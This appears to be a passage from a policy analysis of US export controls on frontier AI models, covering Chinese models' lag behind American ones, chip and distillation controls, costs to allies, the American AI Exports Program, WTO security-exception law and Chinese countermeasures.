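Part of the disagreement comes from timing, because the lag grows every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. American laboratories may therefore have a longer lead than their customers do, but the public date matters more for a transfer rule, because without the rule foreigners could have started using the model around then.

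Small gaps in scores can be misleading because strong models all score close to full marks on older tests. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference between the two countries' best models at about 3%, the lowest on record. In NIST's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions and Mythos Preview scored 93%. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on the private test it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6.

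Each month of lead also gives a larger advantage in capability when models improve faster. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every T months, a model that is t months behind handles tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(t/T). Mozilla estimates t at 4.4 and T at 5.5, which gives a factor of 1.74, so when the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can manage tasks of about 7 hours. If closed models began doubling every 3.5 months, the same lag would give a factor of 2.4. But Mozilla also finds that open-weight models have been doubling faster than closed ones, every 3.9 months, and if that continues the lag will shrink.

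The most worrying evidence is about hacking. Fasano and colleagues reported in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, an ability that Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview about five months earlier. The chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee concluded that Chinese models no longer remain "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Other evidence suggests that a gap remains. Barry still puts it at six to seven months, and AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios in tests by the security firm Irregular. Irregular had never recorded a better result from an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better. Even so, the gap is no longer a safe one, because American models became so much better at hacking in the spring of 2026 that a Chinese model half a year behind can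 still be dangerous.

The second premise is therefore usually true for about two to seven months after an American release, until a rival can download a substitute.

### Whether the control holds

A control on a model delays a rival by the full length of the lead only if nobody steals the weights or reaches the model through a front company. Controls on computing power and distillation can delay the rival longer, because they slow its own work.

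The best recent evidence is a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), published in The Business Times. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is already late, partly because of better defences against distillation, and the new data-centre rule could delay it into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same combined pressure from the American government and laboratories.

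If a control doubled the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year, it would add three months to the company's average lag behind the American frontier, as long as each release still came as close to the frontier as before. Suppose each release is two months behind on the day it comes out. With six months between releases, the lag grows from two months to eight and averages five. With a year between them, it grows from two months to fourteen and averages eight. Smaller updates between major releases and models from other Chinese developers would reduce that gain.

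The data-centre rule also leaves Moonshot some rented chips, so its forecast describes a harsher case than the present one. Chinese developers are also adapting. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built from an older model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times as large. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after Axios, in June, quoted Pukar Hamal, the head of a security company, as saying that China lacked the advanced chips and data for a competitive frontier model. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights became public.

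Washington has sometimes loosened its own controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) quotes American analysts who warned that large sales could narrow the technological gap. If they are right, the government would be using money and goodwill to protect a lead in models while licensing the sale of some of the hardware that shortens it.

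### Five months for defenders

Anthropic made good use of its lead with Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 came out. Somebody still has to write a fix for each flaw, and every user has to install it. But attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 had fewer unknown flaws to look for than they would have had in April.

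AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. It also found that the open-weight substitute is likely to be cheaper when it arrives. A long run in one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker can afford many attempts at that price.

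Project Glasswing was a limited release by the developer, and no government order kept foreigners out. The directive of June 2026 made worse use of time, because for two weeks it cut everyone off from Mythos 5, including American banks and utilities. Under the fourth premise, a control gains nothing if it denies defenders the model for as long as it denies attackers. If officials want to give defenders a head start, they must identify the defenders before cutting anyone off, and many defenders work in allied countries.

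### The price of an extra month

The rough calculation below compares a broad control with a narrow one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month. The other figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes from abroad, and foreign customers who cannot get the newest model spend a quarter less. Withholding the model from every country outside the United States would then cost Anthropic about $540 million a month. If an equivalent Chinese model appears after five months, the total is $2.7 billion.

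A narrow control would bar only customers in countries of concern and companies controlled from there. Anthropic already refuses them, so the lost revenue is close to zero. Suppose this control has a 70% chance of keeping the model from Chinese intelligence until the equal appears, and the worldwide control has a 90% chance. The expected gains are:

- narrow control: 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 months
- worldwide control: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 months

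The worldwide control thus gains one extra month at a cost of $2.7 billion, and allied customers lose access to the model for five months. If suppliers also permanently lose 5% of foreign revenue because customers no longer trust the supply, that adds $1.3 billion in the first year and brings the cost of the extra month to $4 billion.

If the equivalent Chinese model instead appears after two months, about as fast as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the worldwide control gains only 12 days (0.4 of a month) more than the narrow one. It costs $1.1 billion in sales over those two months and the same $1.3 billion in lost trust. That total of $2.4 billion comes to $6 billion for each extra month gained. A shorter lead makes a broad control a worse bargain because the damage to trust does not shrink with the lead.

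These sums overstate Anthropic's loss in one way, since the company would save the cost of serving those customers and could sell some of the capacity to Americans. They also leave out any security benefit. If the extra month let engineers fix a flaw that would have shut down a power grid, it might be well worth $6 billion. But officials would need some reason to expect such a benefit, and to think a narrower control would not have given the engineers enough time.

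### Allied customers and national models

The June directive treated a hospital in Toronto much as it treated a Chinese intelligence service. When Commerce first relaxed the directive, it approved only American organisations. Customers in allied countries had reason to conclude that Washington could cut off their access to an American model overnight by private letter, without accusing them of anything. Switching to OpenAI or Google would have kept their work going in June, but those companies are subject to the same export law.

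Europeans had worried about this kind of dependence for some time. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court, but European politicians cited the case for months. In February 2025 the European Commission had announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to develop national foundation models with government support. Mozilla notes that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code.

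The directive did not prompt these plans, which are all older, but it did turn their supporters' main fear from hypothetical to real. It also made the plans' limits more obvious. A national model a year behind the frontier may translate tax forms well, but it would poorly serve a bank that used Fable 5 to find flaws in its own software.

A cheaper form of insurance is to keep an open-weight model on local servers, where no foreign government can switch it off. A French bank choosing on ability alone would pick a Chinese model. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A broad American transfer rule can therefore increase allied demand for the same Chinese models whose use American exclusion rules are meant to discourage. Ergo, whose weights came out only on 1 December, at least gives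 nervous customers an American alternative.

Chip controls also have a cost for partners. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip for an hour fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 by late November. A drop of that size could have other causes, but an operator in Malaysia that built for Chinese customers has lost some of its market.

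### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration also promotes AI exports alongside its export controls. An executive order of 23 July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program to sell other countries a complete "stack" of American technology, meaning chips, data storage, models, security tools and applications. A country that builds its public services on American chips and models will find it expensive to switch to Chinese ones later.

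According to Fudan University, the Commerce Department gave groups of American companies 90 days from 1 April 2026 to submit proposals. A *pre-set consortium* covers every layer of the stack and keeps a standard package ready for sale, while an *on-demand consortium* forms for one deal and supplies only the layers that deal needs. The Secretary of Commerce chooses the groups in consultation with other departments, and the executive order gives the chosen packages priority for government loans, guarantees and similar help. A ministry that wanted an AI system for its land registry could buy it from one group instead of negotiating with five companies.

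The proposal window was due to close at the end of June. For more than half of that month, Commerce was inviting American companies to export models while forbidding Anthropic to provide its two newest models to any foreigner. A consortium can promise customers reliable service, but it cannot override an export order. Washington could make the offer more credible by exempting named allies from emergency orders in advance or guaranteeing a notice period.

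The Fudan article argues that the program gives Washington control over other countries' AI through a small group of approved suppliers. A Chinese university has reasons to make American terms look oppressive, but Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, made a similar criticism of the chip rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew in March 2026. Under the leaked draft, a foreign buyer of more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had to get security assurances from its government and invest in American AI. Khan worried that Washington would use such worldwide licences to bargain with allies instead of to protect security.

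American officials make the same complaint about Chinese exports. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Both governments want other countries to depend on their AI. The main practical difference for the customer is that a downloaded Chinese model keeps working if relations worsen, whereas a hosted American model may not. An American package that stored the weights in the buyer's own country would remove much of that difference, but the weights would also be easier to steal.

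### A ban by origin under trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to treat each other's products equally in two ways. *Most-favoured-nation treatment* means a country may not treat one member's products worse than similar products from another. *National treatment* means it may not treat imported products worse than similar domestic ones. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) sets out these duties for goods. A separate agreement covers services, and under it national treatment applies only in the sectors that a country has opened.

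Using DeepSeek's model through its website is a service, while a hard drive containing its weights is a good. WTO members have never agreed whether the rules for goods or those for services apply to a download, so a challenge to a ban on downloaded weights would probably rely on both.

Government purchases are mostly outside these rules. A separate Agreement on Government Procurement covers them. China has not joined that agreement, so it has little basis for challenging the Homeland Security order against DeepSeek at the WTO. The General Services Administration's March 2026 draft was riskier because it excluded models from all foreign countries. The EU, Japan, Canada and South Korea are parties to the procurement agreement and could have complained, although it also has a security exception.

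A ban on private use is the more difficult case, and officials have considered it more than once. Zhang (2026) cites an Axios report in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* that the Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open-source models in the summer of 2025, but other officials blocked them, fearing they would stifle innovation. Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026, and Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

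If the United States barred Chinese models but admitted similar French ones, it would break the most-favoured-nation rule almost by definition. It might also break its promise to open its market for computer services, because the WTO's Appellate Body held in a 2005 case about online gambling that banning a service outright amounts to setting a quota of zero.

Washington would answer with the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. It allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could examine whether such an emergency existed.

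A dispute about labels tested the American position more directly. In 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, the United States required goods made there to be marked "China" instead of "Hong Kong". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, filed a complaint. In December 2022 the panel ruled that the requirement treated Hong Kong's goods worse than those of other members and that the security exception did not excuse it. The panel accepted that the United States had serious concerns about Hong Kong, but it read "emergency" in the exception to mean a situation so grave that relations have broken down or nearly done so. The two sides were still trading and cooperating in many areas.

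By that standard, a general ban on Chinese models would probably fail. Washington could point to espionage, distillation and attacks on its networks, which are more direct threats than anything in the Hong Kong case. China would reply that the two presidents made a trade deal in late 2025 and that Washington has since been willing to sell it advanced chips. A ban limited to military suppliers would be safer, because Article XXI has a separate provision for trade that supplies a military establishment. A rule that required every model to pass the same security tests would also be safer, because it would not single out any country.

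Losing such a case would have few direct consequences. The United States appealed the Hong Kong ruling in January 2023, but the Appellate Body has no members because Washington has blocked new appointments, so the ruling never became binding. China's 2022 complaint about American chip controls has not produced a ruling. The greater harm may be to American exporters. If the United States can exclude any Chinese model by declaring a security interest, other countries can use the same reasoning against American models, and the June directive gave them an argument for doing so.

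These rules do less for an allied customer that loses access to an American model. The services agreement mainly protects foreign sellers who want to enter a market, so a Canadian company that wanted to keep buying Fable 5 would have had a weak claim.

### China's countermeasures

China's foreign and commerce ministries protested on 20 October 2026, a day after news of Homeland Security's DeepSeek order broke. The commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause "substantive harm" to China's interests, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the state newspaper Global Times. The "substantive harm" condition means Beijing could choose not to act. DeepSeek probably earned very little from American civilian agencies, and an analyst quoted in the same report expected the order to have limited effect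 on the worldwide use of Chinese models.

China has stronger ways to retaliate outside AI. Its threat to restrict rare earths helped persuade Washington to suspend the affiliates rule in 2025, and a wider American ban on Chinese models could lead China to renew it.

China also has its own transfer rules. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, Beijing added several AI technologies to the licensed category, including software that recommends content by analysing users' data. TikTok's Chinese owner then needed official approval to sell the app's recommendation algorithm. In January 2026 the commerce ministry invoked its technology export rules to review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to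 Singapore.

Beijing has so far let Chinese companies publish their weights for anyone to download. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in March 2026 that China wanted AI to become an international public good. But the House committees cited reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Chinese officials could add model weights to the export catalogue, or privately tell a handful of companies to stop publishing them.

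Such a restriction would take away some of the influence China has gained by giving models away, and Moonshot and Z.AI would lose foreign customers. But it would help American defenders in a way that no American transfer rule can, because criminals outside China could no longer download a near-frontier hacking model from a Chinese laboratory a few months after the American original appeared.
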